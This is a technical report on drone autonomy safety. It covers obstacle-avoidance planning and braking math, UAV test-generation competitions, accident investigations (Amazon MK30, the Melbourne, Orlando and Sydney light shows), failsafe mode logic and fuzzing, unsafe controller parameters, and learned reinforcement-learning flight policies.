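Shrinah and Eder estimate that the simulated drone turns at no more than 13.5 degrees a second, or 1.35 degrees per planning cycle. After one cycle, the left edge is ahead by at most 1.35 points in the formula above. A slightly larger change in the noise sends the drone right again, and because its turns cancel out, it keeps approaching the wall. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues use such erratic commands as a warning sign.

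A designer can stop the hesitation by measuring smoothness from the last chosen direction instead of the current heading. Once the planner has chosen left, the right edge is 60 degrees from that choice and gets 30 more penalty points. But the drone will also take longer to abandon a bad choice, for example when a branch comes into view on the left.

A limited field of view makes these choices harder. A drone with one forward camera, turning at 13.5 degrees a second, needs almost seven seconds to face something directly to its side. In the meantime, the planner has to treat the unseen space as either free or blocked. The drone may fly sideways into a tree that has never been in view if the planner treats the space as free, or stop in an open field until it has looked around if the planner treats it as blocked.

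Memory helps, and PX4's local planner keeps some history of recent readings. But old readings become less reliable as the position estimate drifts and objects move, so planners of this type usually discard them after a while. Suppose a drone flies into a courtyard and the garden is beyond the end wall. The drone turns round and flies out, and its planner discards the record of the wall. The planner then ranks the direct line to the garden best again, so the drone flies back in. A global planner would have kept the courtyard on its map.

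A drone half a metre wide that keeps 1.5 metres from obstacles on both sides needs a gap of 3.5 metres. If each cell of the planner's grid covers six degrees, a single open cell is only about one metre wide at a distance of ten metres. The planner must therefore widen every obstacle by half the drone's width plus the clearance before it looks for openings.

The view also gets worse inside the gap. A forward camera with a 90-degree view sees 45 degrees to each side, so if a wall is 1.5 metres to the left, the camera sees only the part that is at least 1.5 metres ahead. For the part beside the drone, the planner has only stored readings. If it discards them too early and turns towards the goal, the drone can hit a wall that its camera correctly detected a few seconds before.

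### Seeing far enough to stop

Choosing a good direction doesn't help if the drone detects the obstacle too late. A drone flying at ground speed v travels a distance of v·t before it starts to brake, where t is the delay after the obstacle comes within range. This delay includes taking the image, calculating distances, planning, and tilting the aircraft.

It then slows down at a constant rate a. The speed falls to zero after v/a seconds, and the average speed over that time is v/2, so the braking distance is v²/(2a). With a clearance c that should remain at the end, the sensing range R must satisfy

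R > v·t + v²/(2a) + c.

For a drone flying at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) with a delay of 0.4 seconds, braking at 5 m/s² and a clearance of 1.5 metres, this gives

6 + 22.5 + 1.5 = 30 metres.

If the drone first sees the obstacle at 20 metres, it has to fly more slowly. Setting both sides equal gives v² + 4v − 185 = 0, so the highest safe speed is v = −2 + √189, or about 11.7 metres a second. At 15 metres a second, the drone would travel 6 of the 20 metres before braking and hit the obstacle at about 9 metres a second.

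Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so slowing down helps more than faster computing. Halving the delay to 0.2 seconds reduces the required detection range from 30 to 27 metres, while halving the speed reduces it to about 10. For a thin cable that the camera first detects at five metres, the highest safe speed is 4.2 metres a second. A speed limit based on how far away the camera can detect a building is therefore too high for cables.

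The actual braking rate may differ from the one in the formula. A multirotor brakes by tilting backwards, and braking at 5 m/s² while holding a constant height requires a tilt of about 27 degrees. A camera fixed to the body tilts too, so the obstacle may leave its field of view as the drone brakes. A tailwind raises the speed over the ground, and a heavy parcel reduces the spare thrust.

Swerving sometimes takes less distance than stopping. Moving three metres sideways with an acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 1.1 seconds, so the drone flying at 15 m/s would need about 22 metres to swerve, including the delay, compared with 28.5 metres to stop. But swerving requires free space to one side, possibly in an area the camera has not covered, while stopping uses only the space straight ahead.

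### What the UAV Testing Competition found

Since 2024, software-testing researchers have competed to find situations in which PX4-Avoidance chooses an unsafe path. The workshop on Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT) held the first competition, and ICST, a software-testing conference, joined in 2025. By 2026 the two ran it jointly but ranked their entrants separately. Contestants submit a *test generator*, a program that places box-shaped obstacles along a set mission to find layouts in which the simulated drone flies dangerously close to one.

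*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) sets out the first rules. The boxes must stand on the ground, be more than ten metres tall so that the drone cannot fly over them, and not overlap. They must also leave a route the drone can physically fly, so it could complete every valid test safely. The limit was four boxes in 2024 and three in 2025. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) gives the area for the boxes as 70 by 40 metres.

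A flight counts as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of a box. It earns one point below that distance, two below 1 metre and five below 0.25 metres, which in practice means a collision or close to it. The score of a test is

10 × average points / (number of boxes² × flight time in minutes).

A dangerous layout with two boxes therefore scores four times as high as an equally dangerous one with four. The rule favours simple scenes, which are easier to build outdoors and to explain.

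Speed is probably not the main cause of the failures. Shrinah and Eder assume a top speed of 3 metres a second in their approximation of the simulator. A drone at that speed, with the delay and braking rate from the previous example, needs only 3.6 metres to stop with 1.5 metres to spare. A drone that comes too close has more likely chosen a poor path or lost track of an obstacle.

Generators have to search with few simulations because accurate simulation is slow. *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation* (Shrinah and Bennett, 2025) puts the time for 1,000 simulated flights at about 100 hours, or six minutes each. Each generator could run up to 200 simulations per mission in 2024, and up to 100 from 2025.

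The entrants used very different search methods. WOGAN-UAV, the winner in 2024, trains a neural network to produce obstacle layouts and improves it with the results of earlier flights. TUMB, which came second with 52 points to WOGAN-UAV's 53.69, explores a tree of placements in which each new level adds a box. To save computation, AmbieGen uses an ordinary path-planning algorithm in place of the drone, assuming that longer detours are harder to fly. *TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (2025) described a generator that learns by trial and error which placements work and still tries uncertain ones. *OptObstacles at the SBFT 2025 Tool* (2025) described a search over the size, position and rotation of the boxes. Its developers found more near misses than collisions in their first tests.

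Shrinah and Eder won in 2025 with a simpler idea based on how the planner works. The planner's cost function favours directions close to the goal, so the drone follows the side of an obstacle that keeps it pointing closest to the goal, then turns back towards the goal once it is past. Two well-placed boxes can therefore produce an S-shaped path with little room on either side. The generator draws such layouts at random, tests them in a simplified simulator that is about ten times as fast as the full one, and runs only those that look dangerous in the full simulator. The simplified simulator runs the same planning algorithm but leaves out the flight controller and most of the physics, so close passes that appear in both simulators suggest that the planner is at fault.

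Shrinah, Bennett and Eder later counted the results again for the three missions that every edition used. The table shows each year's highest-placed entrant by their count.

| Year | Generator | Tests submitted | Confirmed as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | WOGAN-UAV | 181 | 30 |
| 2025 | Pseudo-Random (Shrinah and Eder) | 114 | 24 |
| 2026 | Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 159 | 43 |

The evaluators again flew at most 20 submitted tests per mission, so the last column shows minimums. In 2024 they picked those tests at random, but in later years the generators selected their own best tests, so the years are hard to compare. The winning generator didn't always find the most failures. In 2025, the generator PALM had 40 confirmed dangerous tests but came fourth because most of its tests scored few points and resembled each other.

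The recount doesn't exactly match the official results. For one mission, it gives the 2025 winner a failure score of 6.54, compared with 5.25 in Shrinah and Bennett's table of the competition results.

These numbers show that the planner often passes too close to one of two large, motionless boxes even though a safe route is available. They are not accident rates, because the generators search for the worst layouts they can find, in a simulator, and test a planner that nobody maintains. The organisers suggested in 2024 that later editions might add trees, buildings, wind and changes of light, but the 2026 edition still used boxes.

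### Predicting which layouts are dangerous

In November 2026, Shrinah and colleagues published a way to run fewer simulations of harmless layouts. They trained a *surrogate*, a small neural network that estimates the result of a simulation without running it. The network takes ten numbers (the width, height, rotation and two centre coordinates of each of two boxes) and estimates the smallest distance between the drone and a box during the flight.

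The researchers first flew one straight reference mission through 2,716 random layouts, and 265 of them (about 10%) were dangerous. They used 80% of these flights to train the network and the rest to check it. To apply the network to a different mission, they shift and rotate one leg of the route until it lies on top of the reference leg. They then generate layouts in batches and keep those with the smallest predicted distance. In further rounds, they replace some of these with layouts that make the collection more varied, as long as the predicted distance stays below 1.5 metres. They run the remaining layouts in the full simulator.

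Across the three competition missions, 375 of 900 simulations, about 42%, found dangerous layouts. Comparing this with the 10% for random layouts somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the random layouts came from a different and simpler mission, and because the 900 simulations exclude the 2,716 used to train the network. Including those gives 640 dangerous layouts in 3,616 simulations, or 18%. The extra training simulations matter less each time someone reuses the network, and the researchers have published both the network and the data.

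A drone does not always behave as it did on the reference leg, even when the new leg has the same geometry. The network's typical prediction error (root mean square) was 0.5 metres on the reference mission and 0.71 metres on a mission that crosses the obstacle area once. It rose to 1.35 metres with two crossings and 1.46 metres with three, where the drone meets the same boxes again on another leg. An error of 1.46 metres is nearly as large as the danger limit. The network can still pick out promising layouts, but its estimate does not prove that a layout is safe.

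On the 2026 scoring, the collection ranked first for variety of layouts on all three missions but only third or fourth for variety of flight paths, as different arrangements of boxes had produced much the same mistake. Another 73 of the 900 simulations reached the 500-second time limit before the drone finished its mission. Some of those drones may have hesitated or gone back and forth, as in the courtyard example, but the published totals do not include causes.

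### A drone above and a cart below

The drone in the competition deals with little besides stationary boxes. An accident at Amazon's test range in Pendleton on 21 February 2025 involved two hazards at once. According to the NTSB's final report, the company was testing the MK30's "safe contingent landing", an automatic landing at a clear spot, during the climb after a delivery. Staff had deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area. The sky was clear, with ten miles of visibility and light wind.

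The MK30 took off at 10:30. While it hovered over the delivery point, an employee deliberately flew a commercial drone above it. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, hitting the cart and coming to rest on the ground beside it. It then made an unplanned vertical climb, started to oscillate and fell to the ground. The accident, which the NTSB times at 10:33, substantially damaged the fuselage and the upper wing struts but hurt nobody.

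Amazon reported no pre-accident mechanical failure or malfunction that would have prevented normal operation. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the aircraft's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control.

Descending was a reasonable response to the drone overhead considered alone, but it was the worst available direction for avoiding the cart. If the MK30 was hovering at its usual delivery height of about four metres and the cart was one metre tall, the drone could descend only 1.5 metres before coming within 1.5 metres of the cart. (The NTSB gives neither height.) Moving sideways might have avoided both the other drone and the cart.

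There are two likely explanations for the choice. The software may not have detected the cart, leaving the planner with wrong information about the space below. Or it may have detected the cart but prioritised avoiding the other aircraft. Many designs handle traffic in a separate module that overrides the normal planner, since a collision in the air is usually worse than a hard landing. Such a module creates a new hazard if it checks its manoeuvre only against other aircraft. The NTSB's account is too short to establish which explanation is correct.

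The climb after the landing is harder to classify. Broken parts played no role earlier in the accident, but the collision with the cart may have damaged the aircraft before it climbed. The report does not explain why the motors sped up again.

Designers can reduce this kind of conflict by checking each possible manoeuvre against all known hazards before choosing one. In the simplified cost function, this means adding a term for the other drone to the same sum and setting fixed minimum distances from both that drone and the cart. Sometimes no manoeuvre meets every limit, so the planner needs an order of priority worked out in advance, because there will be no time to do so in flight.

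### When two drones both choose reasonably

A pilot was steering the other drone at Pendleton. If both drones fly autonomously, each may choose a path that would be safe if the other held its course, but the two choices together may still cause a collision.

If two drones meet head-on and each picks a side at random, half the time they move to the same side of their shared path and remain on a collision course. This is a *mirrored evasion*. They can try again, but drones that detect each other at 90 metres and approach at a combined speed of 30 metres a second have three seconds to avoid a collision. With one attempt per second, all three attempts fail in one encounter out of eight.

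When two drones meet head-on, running identical software can make a collision more or less likely, depending on how the designers wrote the avoidance rule. If both drones turn right, they move apart, because each one's right is the other's left. But both will move to the same side every time if the rule is something like "pass to the north".

Braking is a poor alternative because two drones that each fly at 15 metres a second and both brake as in the earlier example need 2 × 28.5 + 1.5 = 58.5 metres. If only one brakes, it becomes a stationary obstacle in the other's path.

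*Oscillation* occurs when both drones correct for the same problem and then both undo the correction. Suppose two drones need four more metres of separation. Each drone's planner predicts that the other will fly straight and moves its own drone four metres aside, adding eight metres in total. In the next cycle, both planners calculate that there is more than enough room and return the drones to their original lines, where the conflict starts again. Designers can avoid this by having each drone make half the correction. This works only if both follow the rule, because a drone that moves two metres aside for an aircraft that doesn't react gains only half the separation it needs.

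In a *deadlock*, drones stop because each is waiting for another to move. This can happen when two drones arrive at opposite ends of a passage wide enough for only one, or when four drones reach a crossing together and each gives way to the one on its right. Every drone keeps a safe distance, but waiting drains the batteries, and a low battery will eventually force one of the drones to land wherever it is.

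Traffic rules settle many of these cases without radio contact. Pilots of crewed aircraft who meet head-on each turn right, and drones can do the same. Designers can break deadlocks by giving every drone a unique number and letting the lowest go first. Other systems look up the manoeuvre in a policy that engineers have computed by optimisation. But a drone cannot turn right if a building is on that side, and it cannot give way if it is already halfway through a narrow passage. With three or more aircraft, a turn that solves one conflict may create another. All of these methods depend on each drone detecting the others in time.

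Sharing plans is a more thorough solution. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) describes a method for drones that fly in formation behind a leader. Each drone sends the others its *committed trajectory*, the path it will fly unless it finds a better one. This path includes a safe way to continue. Before switching to a new path, the drone checks it against fixed obstacles and the other drones' committed trajectories. If the new path would come too close to any of them at any future moment, the drone keeps to the old one.

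The drones also take turns planning, each in its own time slot. If two drones planned at the same moment, both could find the same gap empty and commit to it. All the paths are free of conflict at the start, only one changes at a time, and each new path must not conflict with any of the others, so they stay that way.

Vielmetti and colleagues recorded no collisions in 100 random trials in a simulated city, and their method clearly outperformed the two kinds of controller they compared it with. But 100 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3% per trial, at 95% confidence. The proof is therefore the stronger evidence, provided its assumptions hold. It assumes that every drone can communicate with every other without delay or bandwidth limits, that planning takes practically no time, and that the drones know where all the fixed obstacles are.

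Real fleets will break some of these assumptions. If a message arrives late, the next drone plans against a path that its neighbour has already abandoned. Longer time slots allow for delays but not for lost messages, and they make each drone wait longer between turns to plan. With 50 drones and slots of a tenth of a second, each drone gets a turn every five seconds. At 15 metres a second, it flies 75 metres in that time. A drone that discovers an unmapped crane cannot wait that long, but if it swerves at once, it leaves the path that all the other drones planned around.

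Position errors also reduce the margin. If two drones each misjudge their position by three metres, paths planned ten metres apart may be only four metres apart when flown. The guarantee also covers only aircraft that take part. A hobby pilot's drone or a rescue helicopter doesn't share a committed trajectory, so the planner has to predict its path and allow for errors in the prediction.

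## Unsafe changes of flight mode and failsafe

Each flight mode has its own rules, so switching modes at the wrong moment can be dangerous even if the map, the position estimate and the planner are all correct. The same is true if the software ignores the pilot's command to switch.

### The autopilot as a state machine

Engineers describe flight-mode logic as a *state machine*, which consists of a list of states and rules for moving between them:

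next mode = f(current mode, event, conditions).

A pilot's switch, a command from the mission software or a low battery can trigger a change of flight mode. Whether the drone can enter the new mode depends mostly on what information is available. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, Return mode needs a valid global position and a home position, while Land mode needs only a local position estimate. If a multirotor loses its position estimate in autonomous flight, PX4 tries Return, then Land, and finally Descend, which needs no position.

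The pilot, the mission software and the failsafes can all command a different flight mode, so the autopilot needs an order of priority. By default, most PX4 failsafes first make the drone hover for a set number of seconds. During that time the pilot can usually override the failsafe by switching modes, but not by moving the control sticks. If several failsafes trigger, PX4 takes the most severe action. The actions range from a warning, through hold, return, land and stopping the motors, to flight termination, which shuts down all the controllers and may release a parachute. PX4 ranks them by how drastically they end the flight, so landing outranks returning even if the drone is above a motorway and its home is an empty field.

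Other versions of PX4 and other autopilots handle the same conflict differently. According to an older edition of PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, the autopilot ignored the action set for a second failsafe while it was responding to the first, and separate code decided what to do. According to *Battery Failsafe*, a manual page for ArduPilot, the other widely used open-source autopilot, a low battery changes nothing if the drone is already returning or landing. A drone may therefore behave differently when an operator copies its settings to a different autopilot.

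Many drones also have a second state machine above the autopilot's. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes mission software with states such as takeoff, flying to a waypoint and hovering. This software steers the drone through PX4's Offboard mode, in which another computer streams target positions or speeds to the autopilot. Each layer may have its own failsafes. For example, developers might set the mission software to react after 20 seconds without a radio signal and PX4 after 60, so that the mission software has a chance to recover first, but changing one timeout without checking the other can remove that chance.

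### Three sensible rules in an unsafe order

The following table shows part of an invented autopilot that always acts on the latest event. A *geofence* is a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross. Here it surrounds a school between the depot and the garden.

| Current mode | Event | Next mode | Purpose of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Battery falls to 30% | Return | Get home with charge to spare |
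| Return | Drone reaches the geofence | Hold | Stay out of the forbidden area |
| Hold | Battery falls to 10% | Land | Land before the motors lose power |

Suppose the battery lasts 20 minutes and is down to 30% at the garden, two kilometres from the depot. At ten metres a second, the direct flight home takes 200 seconds and would leave about 13%. Halfway home, the drone reaches the school's geofence and stops with 22% left. It hovers for about two minutes and 20 seconds, then lands beside the school, perhaps on the road outside. It had enough charge to fly home even with a detour of 300 metres, but it had no rule for going around the geofence.

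An engineer who reviews the table row by row will approve every rule, because the fault appears only when someone follows the rows in sequence. A real autopilot has far more rows than this table.

PX4 would behave differently, because a return triggered by the battery takes priority over a hold triggered by a geofence. That priority alone would send the drone across the school, but in the current development version Return mode also plans its route around the geofence. A similar problem remains, because the same version lets operators add a second boundary inside the main geofence, and PX4 does not check this inner boundary against rally points, which are alternative landing places. A drone returning to a rally point too close to the geofence therefore triggers the inner boundary's action, which is to hold by default. If a pilot had ordered the return, the drone could stop and hover short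 of its landing place.

### Eleven thousand interrupted flights

Chambers and colleagues built SaFUZZ, a tool to find such faults automatically by *fuzzing*, which means running a program many times with varied inputs to see what goes wrong. They tested Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system their own research group has developed over eight years, and ran it with PX4.

SaFUZZ varies the flight mode, the state of the mission software, the command it sends and the delay before sending it. The commands include a pilot taking control and orders to hold, land or return. Some tests also vary the throttle position, the geofence's response, or the amount of wind, satellite-navigation noise and compass interference. In each test, a simulated drone flies a mission until it first reaches the chosen combination of mode and state. SaFUZZ waits for the chosen delay, sends the command and records the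 rest of the flight. It then resets the whole simulation so that one test cannot affect the next.

These tests are harder to judge than the obstacle tests in the previous section, where measuring distance was enough. For example, if the pilot takes control halfway through a mission and the drone still completes it perfectly, the drone has failed. The researchers wrote a decision tree that checks whether the drone did what the command required. It labels each flight as a pass, a failure or invalid, meaning that the intended situation never arose. The tree took about six hours to build and another one or two to correct.

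SaFUZZ ran 11,160 tests in 248 hours, and 77 failed: 10 of 3,600 tests of pilots taking control, 56 of 6,480 tests of failsafe commands, and 11 of 1,080 tests with geofences. It grouped similar failures, picked examples from each group and ran variations of them to find the smallest set of conditions that produced the fault.

This last step mattered in one case where the software sometimes ignored the pilot's switch to Position mode during takeoff. In that mode, the drone should stop and hover under the pilot's control. The researchers ran 20 tests for each range of delays. Every test failed with a delay of up to one second, 65% failed between one and five seconds, and none failed between five and ten. The delay mattered only indirectly. Takeoff began in Stabilized mode and then changed to Offboard, and the team had not known that the pilot's command worked only after that change.

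The process produced 11 distinct cases. Three were false alarms, because the decision tree did not account for PX4 treating two commands as equivalent. One was a fault in PX4, which did not switch off the motors after a landing in Stabilized mode. The other seven involved changes of mode or state in Drone Response. The researchers then tried to reproduce six of those seven with a real six-rotor drone. They left out the seventh because it depended on satellite-navigation noise, which they could not easily control outdoors.

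| Failure in simulation | Result with a real drone |
|---|---|
| Software ignores a land command while hovering | Recurred: the drone began to land, then flew to the next waypoint |
| Software ignores the pilot taking control during takeoff | Recurred |
| Switching back to Offboard during a landing makes the drone alternate between modes and follow an old target | Recurred: the drone nearly crashed and the pilot had to save it |
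| Software ignores the pilot during a return caused by a geofence breach, until after landing | Did not recur |
| Software ignores a return command during takeoff | Recurred |
| Satellite-navigation noise makes the drone alternate between landing and takeoff | Not flown |
| Software ignores the pilot after a geofence warning | Did not recur: the drone responded at once |

The ignored return command is an example of an insufficiency of specification. No one had specified what a drone should do when told to return just after leaving the ground, and the researchers concluded that the software should treat the command as an instruction to land.

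The developers found only one of the seven faults, the ignored land command, during 18 months of work on later versions that included thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights. They fixed it in July 2024 by adding the missing failsafe. The researchers established this by searching 889 code changes for the names of modes and states, reading the 147 that matched, and interviewing the lead software architect. SaFUZZ and the field tests used a version frozen in January 2024, so a later change could have removed another fault by accident. The comparison covers only one system, which the researchers' own group built.

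The result is still striking, and the takeoff fault suggests a reason for it. That fault occurred every time the pilot took over within the first second. But pilots seldom take over a drone that has just started to climb normally, so ordinary test flights will hardly ever trigger the fault.

Both failures that did not recur involved geofences. Chambers and colleagues conclude that the simulator reproduces geofences poorly, and they noticed that the real drone often registered a breach earlier than expected. Passing a geofence test in the simulator is therefore also weak evidence that the real drone would pass. Timing may also explain why the two failures did not recur. In the field, one person watched a screen and told the pilot when the drone had reached the right state, and the pilot then operated a switch. This procedure could easily miss a fault that appears only when the command follows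 within a fraction of a second. A runtime monitor that checks whether each commanded mode change has happened would catch several of these faults in flight, whatever their timing.

### Legal settings that are unsafe together

Autopilots have hundreds of adjustable settings, or parameters, many of which have a permitted range. A combination of values can still make the drone unstable even when each value is within its range.

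The basic controller shows how this happens. To keep a drone level, it applies a correction with three parts: one proportional to the present tilt, one to the tilt accumulated over time, and one to how fast the tilt is changing. Engineers call this a PID controller (for proportional, integral and derivative), and the settings Kp, Ki and Kd fix the strength of each part. For a simplified drone whose angular acceleration equals the correction, the tilt θ follows

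θ″ = −Kp·θ − Ki·∫θ dt − Kd·θ′.

Differentiating once and trying a solution of the form e^(st) gives

s³ + Kd·s² + Kp·s + Ki = 0.

The drone settles after a gust only if all three solutions for s have negative real parts. Under the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, this requires all three settings to be positive and Kp·Kd to exceed Ki.

Suppose that each setting may be anywhere between 1 and 10. With Kp = 4, Ki = 6 and Kd = 2, the product Kp × Kd is 8 and the drone settles. If an operator lowers Kd to 1, perhaps to make the controls feel less sluggish, the product falls to 4 and the drone rocks from side to side, further each time. Both sets of values pass a check that only tests whether each setting is within its range.

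*Control Parameters Considered Harmful* (2021) reported faults of this kind in drone configuration software. Some settings that the software accepted made the drone fly away from its route, and others left it circling within a small area. The paper also describes flying a real drone with settings that had caused a fly-away in simulation. It reports that if nobody corrected such settings in time, even manual control could not restore stability. The most avoidable fault was that the autopilot warned about certain wrong settings when the operator tried to *arm* the drone (enable its motors), but accepted the same settings during flight. In one demonstration, uploading them mid-mission caused a crash.

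*RouthSearch* (2025) presents a tool that uses the Routh–Hurwitz criterion and a step-by-step search to find which combinations of the three settings are valid. In tests on PX4 and ArduPilot across eight flight modes, the tool identified valid combinations with 92.0% accuracy and found 3,850 wrong configurations per 48 hours of searching. Many of these probably lie close together in the same unsafe region, so the three software bugs it uncovered are a better measure of the number of separate problems. An accuracy of 92% is useful for warning an operator but too low to certify a setting as safe.

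Settings can also disable a protection without making the flight unstable. PX4 has a failsafe that sends the drone home when its remaining flight time falls to the time needed to return. To estimate the remaining time for a battery that it measures itself, PX4 needs the battery's capacity, which is unset by default. Without it, this failsafe never triggers and the operator gets no warning. The drone is then protected only by failsafes that trigger at fixed battery levels, and a level that is enough 200 metres from home may be too low at two kilometres.

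### Choosing between hold, return and land

No response is safe in every situation, so a designer cannot avoid these problems by giving the drone the same response to every kind of trouble.

Hovering leaves the most options open and gives a pilot time to think, but it drains the battery and requires a position estimate and enough thrust to resist the wind. Returning brings the drone to a prepared landing place, but it is often the longest flight available, and a return height of 50 metres that clears every roof in town is too low to clear a 60-metre crane. Landing immediately needs little energy or information, but the drone comes down on whatever is below it, which may be a pond or a playground. Stopping the motors is rarely right unless the drone is already on the ground.

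*A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (Mejias and Roberts, 2026) argues that an aircraft in trouble has to find possible landing places, choose the least risky, which is not always the nearest, and then reach it. This is good advice, but a drone in trouble may have lost the information it needs to follow it. PX4's sequence of return, land and descend has this weakness, because the drone has the least control over where it comes down when its information is poorest. A verified backup controller can make the descent steadier, but the drone may still come down in an unsuitable place.

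The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) describes a light show in Melbourne on 14 July 2023 that tested all three responses at once. Soon after taking off beside the harbour, the 500 small drones met winds above their published limit of 8 metres a second. In the show area, the wind was more than twice that limit. The ground computer displayed the wind speed but gave no alert, and the pilot did not know that it displayed this. About a minute and a half after starting the show, the pilot ordered the drones to hold position. By then many could no longer do so, and some had collided.

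Within another minute, the ground computer lost contact with almost 400 drones. Many were in hold, some were trying to return, and others, mostly those with critical errors, were landing where they were. In total, 427 drones ended up in the water. Each response might have suited a single drone, but these drones had no sensors to avoid each other and relied on precise positions and timing, so those holding, returning and landing in the same airspace could cross paths. Reacting to the wind earlier would probably have helped more than choosing better among the three responses. PX4, for example, has a failsafe for high wind, but it takes no action by default.

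A decision to continue a flight can also be unsafe. On 21 December 2024, a drone from a show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, struck and seriously injured a boy, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The final report, as summarised in FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), attributes the accident to human errors, including the pilot's failure to update a geofence before takeoff. The pilot continued the show after losing control of 43 drones and told investigators that intervening could have created more hazards. That concern had some basis, given what happened in Melbourne, but designers cannot count on a pilot to stop a show in time.

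### The Vivid Sydney drone show

On 25 May 2026, 89 drones came down during a show at Sydney's Vivid festival, but nobody was hurt. Cove, in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*, reports that the fleet had 1,000 drones and that six of the 89 landed on boardwalks and a bridge. The operator, Skymagic, said in a statement quoted by LBC (2026) that all 89 had landed in the water, but the ATSB (2026) also lists collisions with the ground.

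Skymagic blamed an "unforeseen change" in radio frequency after takeoff. According to the fullest published version of its statement, in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, this made the positions of some drones less accurate, and those drones made failsafe landings. The pilots then ordered the fleet to stop in the air, assessed the situation and sent the unaffected drones home. Stopping the drones and then sending them home, which had failed in Melbourne, apparently worked for about 900 drones in Sydney, presumably because those drones could still determine their positions and hover in place.

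So far this is the operator's account. Its head of operations, Dyfan Rhys, said in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* that the company was "still investigating all possibilities". The ATSB has not published a cause. When it opened its investigation, it expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

If Skymagic is right, this is a borderline case for this report. Radio interference can corrupt a position estimate while every receiver works to its specification. If that happened, no component failed, and the software decided to land the drones. Whether those decisions were unsafe depends on the alternatives. A drone that no longer knows its position may drift into its neighbours or over the crowd if it tries to hover, so coming down in the harbour may be the least harmful option. The six landings on boardwalks and a bridge are harder to defend, unless the organisers had kept people away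 from those places. Skymagic said that no drone left the show's safety boundary, but the published accounts do not include the boundary's location.

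## Learned policies and language models as decision-makers

Engineers wrote the planners and flight-mode rules described so far and can read them to find mistakes. Some drones instead choose commands with a neural network whose behaviour comes from training, and researchers have begun to let language models decide what a drone does next. Nobody can check such a network line by line, so the case for its safety depends on tests and the limits engineers build around it.

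### How a learned policy chooses a command

A *policy* is a function π that turns an observation o into a command a, written a = π(o). For a drone, the observation might contain the estimated speed and attitude and the direction of the next waypoint, and the command might be a thrust and three rotation rates. The function is usually a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights.

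In *reinforcement learning*, a training program sets these weights by trial and error. A simulated drone flies, and at each step the program calculates a reward r. It then adjusts the weights to make commands that led to high rewards more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ is slightly less than 1, so that later rewards count a little less. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and the drone only has to evaluate the formula.

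Such a policy can become unsafe when it meets conditions that training did not include. A network trained among trees still produces a command when it meets a cable, and nothing in that command shows that the situation is new, so a separate monitor has to detect unfamiliar inputs. A policy can also become unsafe if its reward leaves out a hazard. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *SAGE-LLM* that rewards for drones that chase other drones often overlook the risk of collision, and that penalties for risky behaviour help mainly in situations similar to the training data.

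Finally, the simulator may differ from the aircraft. A real motor may respond more slowly than the simulated one, or a parcel may shift the centre of gravity, so a command that worked in training takes effect too late or turns the drone too far.

### A reward that favours skimming a tree

Suppose that a policy has to fly past a tree to a garden. It earns 100 points for arriving and loses 5 points for each second in the air. A collision ends the flight and gives a total of −200. (The numbers are invented.)

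| Path | Flight time | Points without a collision | Expected points in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims the tree at 0.2 metres | 10 seconds | 50 | 47.5 |
| Goes round at 3 metres | 12 seconds | 40 | 40 |

The simulator has little wind, so skimming ends in a collision only once in 100 flights. The expected score for skimming is 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 200 = 47.5, so training favours it. If p is the probability of a collision, the expected score is 50 − 250p, which is higher than 40 when p is below 4%. A policy that crashes on one flight in 30 would therefore still earn the higher expected reward.

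Outdoors, gusts might raise p to 10%. Skimming would then be worth only 25 points, but the weights are already fixed, so the drone would keep skimming. The reward did not account for the danger of passing too close, and the simulator was too calm to reveal it.

A larger penalty for collisions helps up to a point. With −2,000 instead of −200, skimming is worthwhile only if p is below about 0.5%. But with −10,000, even the wide path has a negative expected score if it fails once in 100 flights early in training, and the highest-scoring policy is not to take off. A designer would do better to deduct points for time spent within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, because this penalises flying too close even when the drone doesn't crash. The planner in PX4-Avoidance also has weights that must be balanced, but an engineer can change its clearance weight and see the effect on the next flight. A learned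 policy has to be retrained, which may also change other behaviour.

### Racing drones

The best-known flight results come from racing, where passing close to obstacles is part of the task. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described Swift in *Nature*. Swift flew through a course of gates using only its own camera and inertial sensors, and its policy set the thrust and rotation rates. The researchers rewarded the policy for moving towards the next gate and keeping it in view, and penalised it for crashing. To make the simulator match the aircraft more closely, they recorded real flights and added the measured errors in perception and motion.

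Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in two it was slower. It therefore lost 8 of 25 races, or 32%, after collisions. That rate is respectable in racing, where human pilots also crash, but would be disastrous for deliveries. Neither the policy's observations nor its reward covered the opponent, so it flew as fast as it could whether it was ahead or behind and did not account for the danger of another drone on the course.

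In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi and then beat three human former champions in a knockout contest. According to the university, it reached 95.8 kilometres an hour with a single forward camera, and its neural network sent commands directly to the motors. This avoids the delay and limitations of a conventional controller, but it also removes a layer in which engineers could have limited tilt or speed. The results don't show how the same policy would behave on a street it had never seen, because the teams prepared for a known type of gate.

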